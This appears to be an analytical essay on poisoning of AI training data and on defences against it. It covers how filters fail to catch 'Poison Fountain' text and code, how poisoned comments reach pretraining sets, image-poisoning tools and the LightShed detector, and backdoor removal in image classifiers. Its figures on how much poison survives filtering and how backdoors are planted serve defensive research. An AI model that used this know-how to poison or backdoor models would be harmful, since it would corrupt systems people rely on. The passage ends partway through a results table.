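A dataset builder who retrained a poison filter on the documents it had rejected would wrongly label about 99% of them as poison, and the new filter would mostly repeat the old one's mistakes. For even half of the rejects to be poison, the old filter could wrongly reject only about one good document in 10,000. By contrast, an email provider that retrained its spam filter on the contents of the spam folder would get nearly all the labels right.

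A second filter might help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, running it on the rejects would leave about 980 poisoned documents and 1,000 good ones, which people could then check by hand. But two filters trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real result would probably be worse.

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a filter catches poisoned documents. A filter that accepted all 10 million documents would be right 99.99% of the time and catch no poison. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which covers the making of an Arabic language model, reports a similar result. On one sample of web text, two quality classifiers had high accuracy but an F1 score of 0, because neither correctly identified a single good document.

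A web-scale builder may still find the poison filter worth using, because it leaves only 10 poisoned documents and removes 1% of the good ones. That loss is small compared with what a builder may discard for other reasons. The Olmo 3 team, for example, trained on only 3.15 billion of the 9.67 billion web documents that survived filtering and deduplication.

Someone building a small specialist dataset can spare fewer pages. Suppose the dataset contains 50,000 pages of advanced mathematics. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter would remove 500 good pages, some of which might be the only ones on their subject. The loss could be much larger, because a rate measured on ordinary web pages may not hold for unusual ones. Li and colleagues found that a standard rule against documents with too few letters removed valuable pages full of formulas. If the poison filter wrongly rejected 20% of the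 mathematical pages, the builder would lose 10,000 pages.

But a small dataset is easier to check by hand. At a minute per page, one person could review 500 rejects and restore the good ones in a little over eight hours, while the 100,980 rejects in the larger example would take almost 1,700 hours. A specialist builder could therefore use the filter to choose pages for review and let a person decide which to delete.

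### Builders who reused what they had rejected

Some builders have used rejected or low-quality material to design their filters. The makers of FineWeb did so after a mistake. They had removed near-duplicates across all of Common Crawl's releases at once, which discarded 90% of one release from 2013. They then trained models on each part and found that the 10% they had kept was worse than the 90% they had removed. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and bad formatting.

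They then used the overly deduplicated version of that release as an example of low-quality data, and a version deduplicated separately from other releases as an example of high-quality data. After comparing the two on more than 50 statistics, such as the share of lines that end in punctuation, they derived 16 possible filtering rules and tested them by training models. They adopted three, which together removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. The bad material was useful because the team had a comparable good version and had measured the difference, rather than relying on a filter to identify bad material.

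Li and colleagues used rejected documents to find out which rules were too strict. The documents were useful for this because so many of them were good. The team sampled the effects of each standard rule, checked them with a model and by hand, and then dropped five rules and loosened three. They also exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from all the rules. The revised rules kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, whereas the original ones would have kept 12.7 billion.

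*MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a filter for Turkish text that was trained directly on earlier rejections. The builders wanted to remove grammatical but worthless pages, such as gambling promotions and advertisements. A language model scored about 6,000 documents, and the builders trained a classifier on those scores. They then trained a fastText filter on about 480,000 of the classifier's decisions to keep or discard a document. The filter was about 90 times faster than the classifier and agreed with it 94.4% of the time on new text. But the classifier itself had matched the language model's exact score only 70.7% of the time. Reusing its decisions made filtering faster but added no new information about which documents were bad.

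Repeating the process doesn't seem to help much either. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) fed a classifier's predictions back to it as training data. The first round improved the results, but later rounds did not, and they sometimes made the resulting language models worse. The paper concluded that the classifier's quality depended mainly on the original examples.

*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tries bad examples that are closer to Winston's near misses. As an alternative to random documents, it uses ones that scored between the 50th and 75th percentiles on a preliminary classifier. These should be harder to distinguish from good documents, but a page that scores above half of the web may well be good, in which case its label is wrong.

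None of these builders trained a filter on documents known to be poisoned. Laboratories may do so privately, but there appears to be no published example from a text pretraining pipeline. Enough poisoned documents are available to train such a filter. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and used them to test existing filters.

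## Whether web filters catch deliberately poisoned text and code

Published web filters are bad at telling Poison Fountain's output from genuine material of the same kind. They keep nearly all of its code, and when they reject its text, they do so because of its format, not its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found this by running the 2,000 responses they had collected through reconstructions of four public pipelines.

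### How much of the output is wrong

Three of the researchers read a random sample of 322 documents. They called a document defective if it used a programming function that doesn't exist, misused a real one, stated a false fact or contained broken logic. By majority vote, they judged 219 documents (68.0%) defective, with similar shares for code (66.5%) and text (69.6%).

The errors are easy to miss. One program has two branches swapped, so it writes an empty value when it has real data to save. A sports report reads normally but covers a game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that doesn't exist. Over half of the code documents misuse a real function, and 41.8% of the text documents state a made-up fact.

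The auditors found nothing wrong with the other 32% of the sample. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the output as negative examples, because they would label these documents as bad based on their origin. If the sample is representative, a filter trained on the full collection would learn from over 600 documents that are labelled bad but may be good.

### Code

The code pipeline came from StarCoder2, a family of open programming models. It removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub and 95.3% of code from The Stack, an already filtered public collection.

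The pipeline's filtering lowered the share of defective programs among those audited from 66.5% to 65.2%. A filter that responded to errors would have lowered it much further.

Simple automatic checks wouldn't have helped. Of the poisoned programs, 99.7% were syntactically valid and only 3.0% failed a check for unresolvable imports. By comparison, 10.0% of the programs from The Stack failed the import check, so a builder who used it would reject genuine code at a higher rate than poisoned code.

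StarCoder2's training data comes from code repositories rather than web pages, so these figures apply only if someone uploads Poison Fountain's code to public repositories. At least one tool automates such uploads, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

### Text

The results for text varied far more between pipelines. The table gives the share of documents that each one kept.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
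|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

DCLM's pipeline discards nearly everything, so the fact that it kept only 0.1% of Poison Fountain's text is weak evidence that it catches poison. It kept only 1.2% of the pages already in FineWeb. The unfiltered pages are also a poor comparison, because only 28.1% of them were in English. Of those that passed a language check, FineWeb's pipeline kept 33.2% and C4's kept 46.8%. FineWeb's pipeline therefore kept Poison Fountain's text less often than ordinary English pages, and C4's kept it about as often.

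One rule accounted for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain's text. It requires most of the words in a document to contain a letter, and it comes from a set that DeepMind published with its Gopher language model. Technical documentation often fails this rule because it contains many numbers and symbols, and most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation. C4's pipeline doesn't include the Gopher rules, which is probably why it kept so much more of the text.

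To test whether the pipelines rejected the poison because of its errors, the team ran 2,000 pages of genuine documentation from seven open-source projects through them. FineWeb's pipeline kept 0.3% of these pages, compared with 1.6% of the Poison Fountain text written as documentation.

FineWeb's pipeline must have kept poison written in styles other than documentation much more often. In a sample of 50 text documents, 41 were written as documentation and 7 as news. If those proportions hold, the pipeline must have kept roughly two thirds of the text that wasn't documentation to reach 13.0% overall. This rough estimate from a small sample suggests that fluent false news passes nearly as easily as the pages already in FineWeb.

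These results weaken the claim that saboteurs supply free training material. A builder who collected the text FineWeb rejected would find Poison Fountain's text mixed with genuine documentation that had failed the same rule. A classifier trained on that collection would mainly learn to reject documentation. Most of the poisoned news articles and programs would be in the accepted data, unlabelled.

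Filters that measure how natural a text looks don't solve the problem either. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, so a filter that removed improbable text would tend to remove FineWeb's pages before the poison. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also scored the poison slightly higher on average than FineWeb's pages (1.21 against 1.14), although both averages are far below its usual cut-off of 3.

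The team also tested three published attacks that other researchers had already shown to work on models. The pass rates of the poisoned documents and their clean originals never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned versions passed more often.

### Crawler tarpits

Other saboteurs try to waste crawlers' time with tarpits, which serve an endless supply of generated pages that link to one another. Zhang and colleagues ran a crawler on an ordinary site and on a tarpit called Iocaine. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests, but on Iocaine it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when the team stopped it at 1,500 requests.

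The text in these mazes is far cruder than Poison Fountain's. Iocaine's pages contain little more than titles, links and strings of words. Nepenthes, another tarpit, picks each word according to what followed similar words in a source text, which produces sensible phrases but incoherent pages. The three text pipelines kept 0% to 6.7% of the pages from these tools.

A third tarpit, which a blogger had built for his own site, passed FineWeb's pipeline 69.1% of the time. When the team rebuilt its page format and filled it with their own meaningless text, the pipeline kept 91.9% of the pages. A small formatting change cut that to 16.4%, even though the text was just as meaningless.

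### What has reached public datasets

Poison can't affect a model unless a crawler collects it. Zhang and colleagues checked eight addresses that people on Reddit had disclosed as serving generated text or code. Common Crawl's releases from January to June 2026 contained 564 distinct documents from three of them: 495 from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from the blogger's tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. (They found another 4,353 on two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which nobody had disclosed on Reddit.)

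The tools' developers ran all three addresses. The list also included one independent site that served Poison Fountain's output, and Common Crawl had no record of it. There may be many undisclosed others, but this is very little evidence that the project's recruits have got its output into the archive.

FineWeb contained even less. The team searched more than 443 million of its documents and found one page from the Nepenthes maze, a passage of nonsense about the Red Sox, the Dutch and Las Vegas. Released versions of FineWeb stop at June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so they can't show whether Poison Fountain's output would have got in.

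### Fingerprints and language models as detectors

Fingerprinting whole documents fails against Poison Fountain because 98.0% of the 2,000 responses were unique. But a dataset builder might hope that smaller pieces recur, such as an invented name or function.

Zhang and colleagues looked for pieces that recurred across the 2,000 documents, but every error the auditors had confirmed appeared exactly once. The recurring pieces were harmless, such as licence notices and the names of real functions. The team also tried flagging any name in a program that was missing from a reference list. They built the list from half of The Stack and tested it on the other half, where this method flagged 61.5% of the genuine names as fabricated.

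Fingerprints are more useful against tools that reuse their pages. Common Crawl had captured the blogger's tarpit 179 times, but removing duplicates left only 55 documents.

Commenters on Hacker News had suggested that a small language model would be enough to detect the poison. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same definitions as the human auditors and asked them to label the same documents. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when labels agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, whereas the three people had agreed with one another at 0.92. Three models flagged close to the right share of documents as defective, but they reached that share partly by flagging documents that were not defective.

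The best of them, Kimi-K2, flagged 59.6% of the documents and agreed with the human auditors on 80%. This implies that it caught about 79% of the defective documents and wrongly flagged about 18% of the rest. At that rate, filtering Olmo 3's 9.7 billion documents with it would remove about 1.7 billion good ones. But the rate on ordinary pages could be quite different, because the "good" documents in this test also came from Poison Fountain and may contain errors that the auditors missed.

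None of the six was among the strongest models available in 2026, and stronger ones might do considerably better. The models had most trouble with broken logic and misused functions, which readers can often spot only by following the whole document. A builder would also have to pay for a model to read every document that closely.

### Detectors trained on poisoned examples

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor, apparently, anyone else has published a detector or language model trained on Poison Fountain's output, so there is still no direct test of whether this sabotage helps dataset builders.

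The closest result for code is discouraging. *Train in Vain* (2026) presents a way to poison code without breaking it and tests whether a classifier can detect the poison. The classifier was trained on 100,000 examples, half of them poisoned, but it never became usable because any threshold that caught more poison also flagged too much clean code. The paper suggests that the classifier found no stable pattern because the method kept varying the form and position of what it inserted, but doesn't claim that the poison is undetectable in principle. Poison Fountain's programs often contain real errors, which may give a classifier more to learn from.

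Detectors that learn only what normal data looks like have also done badly. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three of them, and a language model that judged quality, on a set of mathematics problems with 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 clean ones. The most promising result was an F1 score of 0.378, with most of the poisoned examples missed.

Pairing each program in Poison Fountain's output with its original may be more useful than training on the output directly. The real function names and licence notices suggest that the service alters existing programs. If a builder could find the originals, each pair would form a near miss, though someone would still have to separate the planted errors from harmless changes.

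There is also little evidence about what this kind of text would do to a model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studied models trained on web text mixed with gibberish or with abrupt changes of language, and found that sensitivity to the poison depended on the model's size and on how far its training had progressed. Fluent text with wrong facts could have quite different effects.

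### Poison in the comments

Saboteurs don't need their own websites if they can post comments on other people's. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often an attempt to plant a comment would end up in a training set. Their method, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

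For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments in saved copies of such pages with short questions and answers, so they never posted anything on a live site. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and Olmo 3's filters kept 5.5% of the pages that contained them. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%.

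At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents, which automated posting makes feasible. But the estimate counts any page with a comment section as open to attack. In the researchers' breakdown by platform, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have a success rate of about 0.03%. The sites' moderation and spam filters would reduce it further.

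The filters kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments, not much more than the 5.5% they kept of pages with planted ones. This makes sense, because the filters judge whole pages and the planted text averaged under 40 words. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments repeatedly, using feedback on which ones had survived, the survival rate didn't improve significantly. Whether the poison gets through seems to depend mostly on the page around it. If so, a builder would learn very little about poison from the rejected pages.

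Some builders also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had passed every filter, using GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Rewriting removed nearly all the poison that looked strange. Gibberish answers survived in 1.2% of documents, and the trigger for a backdoor meant to produce harmful answers survived in 6.7%. But the backdoor's harmful content survived in 70.0%, and claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

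Rewriting therefore looks like a strong defence against the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. If only 1.2% of the poisoned documents survived rewriting, an attacker would have to get about 21,000 past the other filters to leave 250. Rewriting is much weaker against false claims, since a faithful paraphrase of a page that gives the wrong radius for the Earth will repeat the error.

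Graf and colleagues then measured whether such claims affect a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They tested how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. They repeated the test after fine-tuning the models on clean conversations and safety examples. The table shows how far the poison shifted the models' preferences, in percentage points, when it made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

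| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The shift after pretraining was about the same at every size, but fine-tuning removed more of it from the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, and the two largest kept under 15%. Each pair of companies had only 20 held-out test pairs, so the shifts of one to three points may be noise.

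With a hundredth as much poison, the shift after pretraining grew with model size, from 3.0 points to 11.2. The larger models were trained on more text, so at the same percentage their training data contained more poisoned comments. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. Fine-tuning cut the largest model's shift to 2.3 points.

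These results are somewhat reassuring about opinions planted in comments, though commercial models are far larger than the ones tested. They don't show that fine-tuning would remove a backdoor, because ordinary fine-tuning data is unlikely to contain the trigger.

### Blocking by source

Because content is a poor guide to whether a document is poisoned, Zhang and colleagues suggest that builders use public disclosures of poisoned addresses. People had posted all three captured addresses on Reddit, so a builder who read those posts could have removed the 564 documents without assessing their content.

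The Pravda network is a good test of this approach. It is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda, probably in part to influence language models. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

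Those pages share a web address, so a builder could remove them all with a single rule. DFRLab and a partner organisation, CheckFirst, already track the network's output on a public dashboard. The rule would have almost no false positives, since a builder would hardly want anything else from the site. Blocking by source works very well in this case, but only if the builder knows about the site before training begins. A chatbot that searches the web, by contrast, can start ignoring a site at any time.

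Retraining from scratch is probably not the only remedy for a poisoned model, though DFRLab says it is. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning removed much of the poisoning's effect.

The audit doesn't show that any model has learned from Pravda. DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had memorised articles by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of Pravda's articles existed, so DFRLab used older propaganda. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. But DFRLab couldn't get it to reproduce anything from a site in another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta's filters may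 have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

Common Crawl's crawler missed the text of some propaganda because it doesn't run scripts. Glassbridge, a network of sites that spread Chinese state media, used pages whose text appears only after a browser runs a script, so the crawler saved them as empty pages. Graf and colleagues found that the same limitation keeps out most online advertising. It also kept out one of the eight addresses that Zhang and colleagues checked. A dataset builder who switched to a crawler that runs scripts would lose this accidental protection, at least against sites like Glassbridge's.

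A list of bad addresses is less useful when the poison appears on sites that also have good pages. Poison Fountain's recruits serve its output from their own addresses, so a builder who blocks only the project's address will miss all of it. A list can also miss copies on other sites. Llama reproduced, almost verbatim, a Chinese state broadcaster's press release that Glassbridge sites had carried. Press releases usually appear on many sites, so blocking Glassbridge alone might not have kept it out.

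Comments are the hardest case, because blocking every site that accepts them would remove a large and ordinary part of the web. Graf and colleagues instead propose filtering the parts of a page by their source. Extraction software could remove comments or send them through stricter filters, and dataset builders could compare captures of the same page to find text that visitors added later. The hobbyist's page about satellites would then stay in the dataset without its comments.

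## Detectors trained on the output of image-poisoning tools

Detectors trained on poisoned examples have worked far better for images than for text or code. Dataset builders can download the same free tools that artists use to poison their pictures before posting them. A builder who runs one of these tools on a clean picture gets a poisoned copy to compare with the original, whereas Poison Fountain supplies only the poisoned version.

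### What Glaze and Nightshade do to a picture

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from pictures paired with captions. Glaze and Nightshade, tools from a team at the University of Chicago, make small changes called perturbations to a picture's pixels. People barely notice these changes, but they alter what a model learns from the picture.

Glaze is meant to stop people from imitating an artist's style by fine-tuning an image generator on a handful of the artist's works. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025), Glaze picks a different style and makes a hidden copy of the artwork in that style. It then adjusts the original's pixels to move a model's internal description of the picture towards that of the copy. A model that trains on the result learns a distorted version of the artist's style.

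Nightshade alters images to corrupt what a model learns about a concept, such as "dog". An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but the model's internal representation of it moves towards that of a cat. If enough of these pictures are captioned "dog", the model learns the wrong meaning for the word. *Nightshade* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, reported that fewer than 100 poisoned images could corrupt a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL. So few can be enough because even very large datasets contain relatively few images of many concepts. The damage also spreads to related words, so poisoning "dog" affects "wolf" and "puppy" too.

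### How LightShed finds and removes the perturbation

None of the defences tested in the Nightshade paper was a detector trained on the tool's own output. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, built one. In outline, it works like this:

1. The researchers run the public tools on clean images. Each clean image x gives a poisoned version x′, and the perturbation is the difference between them, δ = x′ − x.
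2. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed version. Most autoencoders try to reproduce the whole picture. This one learns to ignore the picture and reproduce only the perturbation.
3. Given a new image, the network produces its estimate of the perturbation, δ̂. A clean image has no perturbation, so the estimate should be almost blank. If the estimate contains enough variation, LightShed flags the image as poisoned.
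4. LightShed subtracts the estimate from the flagged image, which leaves x′ − δ̂, an approximation of the original.

According to Martin and colleagues, LightShed measures the variation in the third step with Shannon entropy. If p_i is the share of the estimate's pixels that have the value i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

LightShed flags any image whose estimate has an entropy above a threshold. A blank estimate has the same value everywhere, so its entropy is 0. An estimate whose pixels are spread evenly over 16 values has an entropy of 4 bits.

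The detector caught 99.98% of the images poisoned with Nightshade and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. None of the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested on Poison Fountain's output did nearly as well.

A detector that correctly passes every clean image in a test may still flag some clean images on the web. If poisoned images are rare there, even a tiny false-positive rate would mean that many of the flagged images are clean. But a false positive would probably do a dataset builder less harm than one from a text filter, because LightShed keeps the picture and only subtracts a faint pattern from it.

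Foerster and colleagues say that LightShed generalises across perturbation techniques, so a single model can recognise images altered by different tools, including Glaze. Martin and colleagues add that LightShed reconstructs perturbations accurately even when someone has applied two tools to the same image or moderately processed it afterwards.

A detector can recognise several tools it was trained on more easily than one it wasn't, and tools can differ a great deal. Mist, for example, targets the process by which an image generator gradually turns noise into a picture. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) ran a user study on Mist in which general-purpose image models did significantly better than LightShed. A builder will therefore probably need new training examples when a new tool appears.

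### Why this works for pictures

Each poisoned image is a near miss in Winston's sense, because it differs from the clean version only in the perturbation, so the perturbation must be what makes it bad. The labels are also reliable, because the builder knows that the tool altered every image labeled as poisoned, whereas some of Poison Fountain's documents may contain no errors.

The builder can also choose which pictures to run through the tool. If the detector performs poorly on watercolours, the builder can poison another thousand of them. An attacker's own submissions would rarely happen to fill such gaps in the detector's training data.

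Detection depends on the perturbations having something in common. Martin and colleagues found that the perturbations from both tools have a regular structure, closely tied to the content of the picture, and that applying the tools one after the other made this structure easier to detect. The Glaze Project website compares Glaze to a new dimension of the art that is different for each piece, and says that an attack will have difficulty unless the attacker knows exactly which dimension Glaze has used. LightShed doesn't need information about how Glaze chose a perturbation, because it can learn from examples what the results look like.

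Poison Fountain's confirmed errors never recurred, so a detector for them would need information about which functions exist and which baseball teams are real. Training on pairs of documents alone wouldn't provide that information.

The researchers behind LightShed made its training examples themselves rather than taking them from failed attacks, and could have made the same ones if no artist had ever posted a poisoned picture. Pictures posted by artists would have been less useful, because a dataset builder usually lacks the clean original and doesn't know whether the artist used a poisoning tool. The tools' developers helped the researchers by giving the software away, though they had little choice if they wanted many artists to use it. Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded over 8.8 million times in total, according to LightShed's project page.

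A detector for Nightshade is also useful only because Nightshade exists. At best, it undoes the harm Nightshade does to dataset builders, who still have to pay to build and run the detector.

### A picture can't change after someone has copied it

A similar method had already worked on photographs of faces. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, studied Fawkes and LowKey, two tools for altering photos of yourself before posting them. The tools are meant to make a facial recognition system trained on the altered photos fail to recognise an ordinary photo of the same person.

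For each tool, the researchers trained a detector on clean and altered photos of 25 people, then tested it on photos of 20 other people. About 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered, and it flagged about 99.8% of the altered photos. This shows that a detector can work on photos of people who weren't in its training data, but each detector was tested on the same tool it was trained on.

They also trained a recognition system to ignore the alterations by showing it clean and altered photos of the same people. Before this training, the system made mistakes on 55% to 77% of photos of people who had used the tools, compared with 8% of photos of people who hadn't. Afterwards, it made no more mistakes on the tools' users than on the average person.

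The broader argument is that a person has to choose an alteration before posting a photo, while the company that collects the photo can choose how to process it months or years later, when it may have a better detector or a recognition system that the alteration doesn't affect. The person can't go back and change the company's copy. The alteration therefore has to defeat every method that anyone will invent while the photo is still useful, because the company needs only one that works.

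Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as a game with rounds. If the company finds a method in the tenth round that defeats all the alterations from the first nine, it can train on the photos from those rounds and ignore newer ones until it can handle them too. They conclude that there is no real arms race, because a better tool protects only photos that people haven't posted yet.

The history of Fawkes fits this argument. Its makers released the first version in July 2020 and a major update in April 2021. The update completely defeated one older recognition system when a person applied it to all of their photos. But when half of the photos were altered with the first version and half with the update, the system made mistakes only 6% of the time. Neither version worked against MagFace, a recognition system published in March 2021 that was not designed to resist Fawkes.

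Training on altered photos may also have improved recognition of ordinary ones. MagFace's top match was correct for 96.6% of photos, and counting its second match as well raised this only to 96.8%. Replacing that second match with the top match from a system that resisted the alterations worked much better, because the two systems made different mistakes. This may be an exception to the rule that such detectors and defences only undo harm. But the researchers also used a resistant system that hadn't been trained on altered photos, so the benefit may come from combining two very different systems.

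The argument is a little weaker for art than for faces. A face changes slowly, so a company can rely on old photos for years, but an artist keeps producing new work, and a builder who wants the latest pictures has to deal with the latest version of the tool. A company that trains a model this month also can't use a detector invented next year, and if it trains on poisoned pictures, it has to repair or replace the model.

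The argument seems right for pictures already archived, though, and it applies equally to text. A builder who saved Poison Fountain's documents can search them again whenever a better detector appears. This is a good reason to keep raw data and rejected examples even when they have no immediate use.

### How the artists' side can reply

The Chicago team has responded to new attacks by updating its tools. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that simple processing could defeat Glaze and similar tools. One method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a picture, then uses a model to restore it at a higher resolution, which removes much of the perturbation along with the noise. The Glaze Project adjusted Glaze to resist this method and said that artists would update their tools and "re-glaze their images as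 needed".

An update to Glaze can protect new pictures, but applying it to an old picture doesn't affect copies that a company has already made. Each public update also provides new training data. *GLEAN* (2024) describes a network trained to remove perturbations from images made with Glaze 2.1, which was supposed to be more resistant, and calls its results promising.

An image-poisoning tool could give builders less useful training data by using a different secret setting for each user. A detector trained on the builder's own copy of the tool might then fail on other users' pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raised this possibility in 2021, but said that no existing tool did this and that nobody yet knew how to design one that would. Secret settings also wouldn't stop a company from waiting for a better image model.

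The Chicago team has also questioned whether removal works as well as its inventors claim. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), the team tested IMPRESS, an earlier removal method, and found that it had little effect for artists other than well-known historical figures already in the model's training data. It also made imitations worse when applied to clean images. The same tests would be sensible for any removal method, including LightShed, because a high detection rate doesn't show that a model can learn an obscure artist's style from the cleaned pictures.

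*Nightshade* also objects that any detector has to process millions or billions of images. This is true, but it may not cost much. Suppose a detector takes a hundredth of a second per image on a rented processor that costs $2 an hour. Five billion images would take about 14,000 hours and cost about $28,000, which is small compared with the cost of training a large image generator. LightShed's removal step would add almost nothing, because the network has already estimated the perturbation. A detector would have to be a great deal slower to make the search unaffordable.

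The paper's best reply is that detection can give artists what they wanted, since Nightshade acts as a "do-not-train" filter if a builder detects its images and throws them away. Shawn Shan, one of the tool's creators, told The Markup in *Meet Nightshade a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023) that the team had made bad data hard to separate from good so that companies would have a reason to work with artists. An accurate detector removes the threat to the model, but a company that only discards the images it detects still has to do without them or ask for permission.

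The loss could matter for particular subjects. The Nightshade paper gives the hypothetical example of Disney applying the tool to its images of Cinderella. Discarding them all would barely shrink a dataset of billions of images, but the builder would lose many of the best pictures of that character.

LightShed's removal step is therefore a bigger threat to artists than its detector, because it returns the pictures to the training set. Its creators present the work as a warning. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, a co-author, told the University of Cambridge he saw it as "a chance to co-evolve defenses", and the team releases its code only on request, for research. Better tools could help artists with future work, but not with pictures that companies have already collected. The Glaze Project says that Glaze is not a permanent solution.

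### Removing poison without training on it

Builders may soon not need poisoned examples to learn how to remove poison from images. Pleimling and colleagues gave ordinary image-editing models a written instruction to remove noise from protected pictures. They didn't train the models on any tool's output or adapt them to any tool. The method defeated six protection schemes in eight case studies, which also covered watermarks and protection against deepfakes. It outperformed specialised methods, including some trained on pairs of protected and unprotected images, in all four studies that included a comparison.

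More capable models did better, as one would expect from the argument about waiting. The researchers also used one of their own models to help design perturbations meant to survive removal, but the model could still remove them easily.

This makes the training data that the tools provide less valuable, but not useless. FLUX, one of the models in the study, has 12 billion parameters, so running it on every picture in a web-scale dataset would be expensive. It might also change details in clean pictures. A builder could instead train a small detector on the tools' output to find the poisoned pictures, then run the large model only on those.

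## Using poison found in a training set to remove its effect

LightShed could use any number of poisoned pictures because the tools for making them were free to download. A builder who suspects that an unknown attacker has already poisoned a dataset has no such tool and doesn't know which items are bad. But the builder can train a model on the data and watch how it learns, because poison that works tends to leave detectable signs during training. Since at least 2021, researchers have used these signs to identify some of the poisoned items, then used those items to remove the backdoor.

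Most of the early work concerned image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "dog" and "ship". An attacker adds a pattern called a trigger, such as a small grid, to some training pictures and usually changes their labels to one target class. A model trained on these pictures will then put almost any picture with the trigger into that class. Researchers judge a defence by the attack success rate, which is the share of pictures with the trigger that the model puts in the target class, and by clean accuracy, which is the share of ordinary pictures that it classifies correctly.

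### Poisoned pictures are easier to learn

During training, a classifier gives some probability p to the label that each picture has in the dataset. Its loss on that picture is

ℓ = −ln p

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) poisoned a tenth of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, with each of nine attacks in turn. The loss is near 0 when the model is confident of the label and about 2.3 when it is guessing among ten classes. It always fell much faster on the poisoned pictures than on the clean ones, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the data). This makes sense, because a fixed grid added to the poisoned pictures is a single clue, while a model needs many clues to recognise a dog.

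A builder can't simply delete the pictures with the lowest loss, though. Some poisoned pictures keep a high loss, and several attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned pictures. Later in training, many clean pictures have a low loss too. Li and colleagues therefore widened the gap between the two groups and found another use for the pictures they caught. Their method takes 100 epochs:

1. For the first 20 epochs, the builder trains on everything with a modified loss, the average of sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ, where γ is 0.5. If a picture's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. If it is below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Clean pictures therefore hover around 0.5, which corresponds to 61% confidence in the label, while the loss on poisoned pictures falls so fast that they escape.
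2. The builder isolates the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss.
3. For 60 epochs, the builder trains normally on the whole dataset to recover the accuracy that the first step held back.
4. For the last 20 epochs, the builder minimises (average ℓ on the other pictures) − (average ℓ on the isolated pictures). The minus sign means that training now raises the loss on the isolated pictures, so the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class.

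Li and colleagues tested the first step on BadNets, a simple attack that stamps a grid on a tenth of the pictures. The modified loss raised the share of isolated pictures that were poisoned from 26% to 100%.

The next table gives their results when 500 of the 50,000 pictures were poisoned and they isolated 500. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
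|---|---|---|---|---|---|
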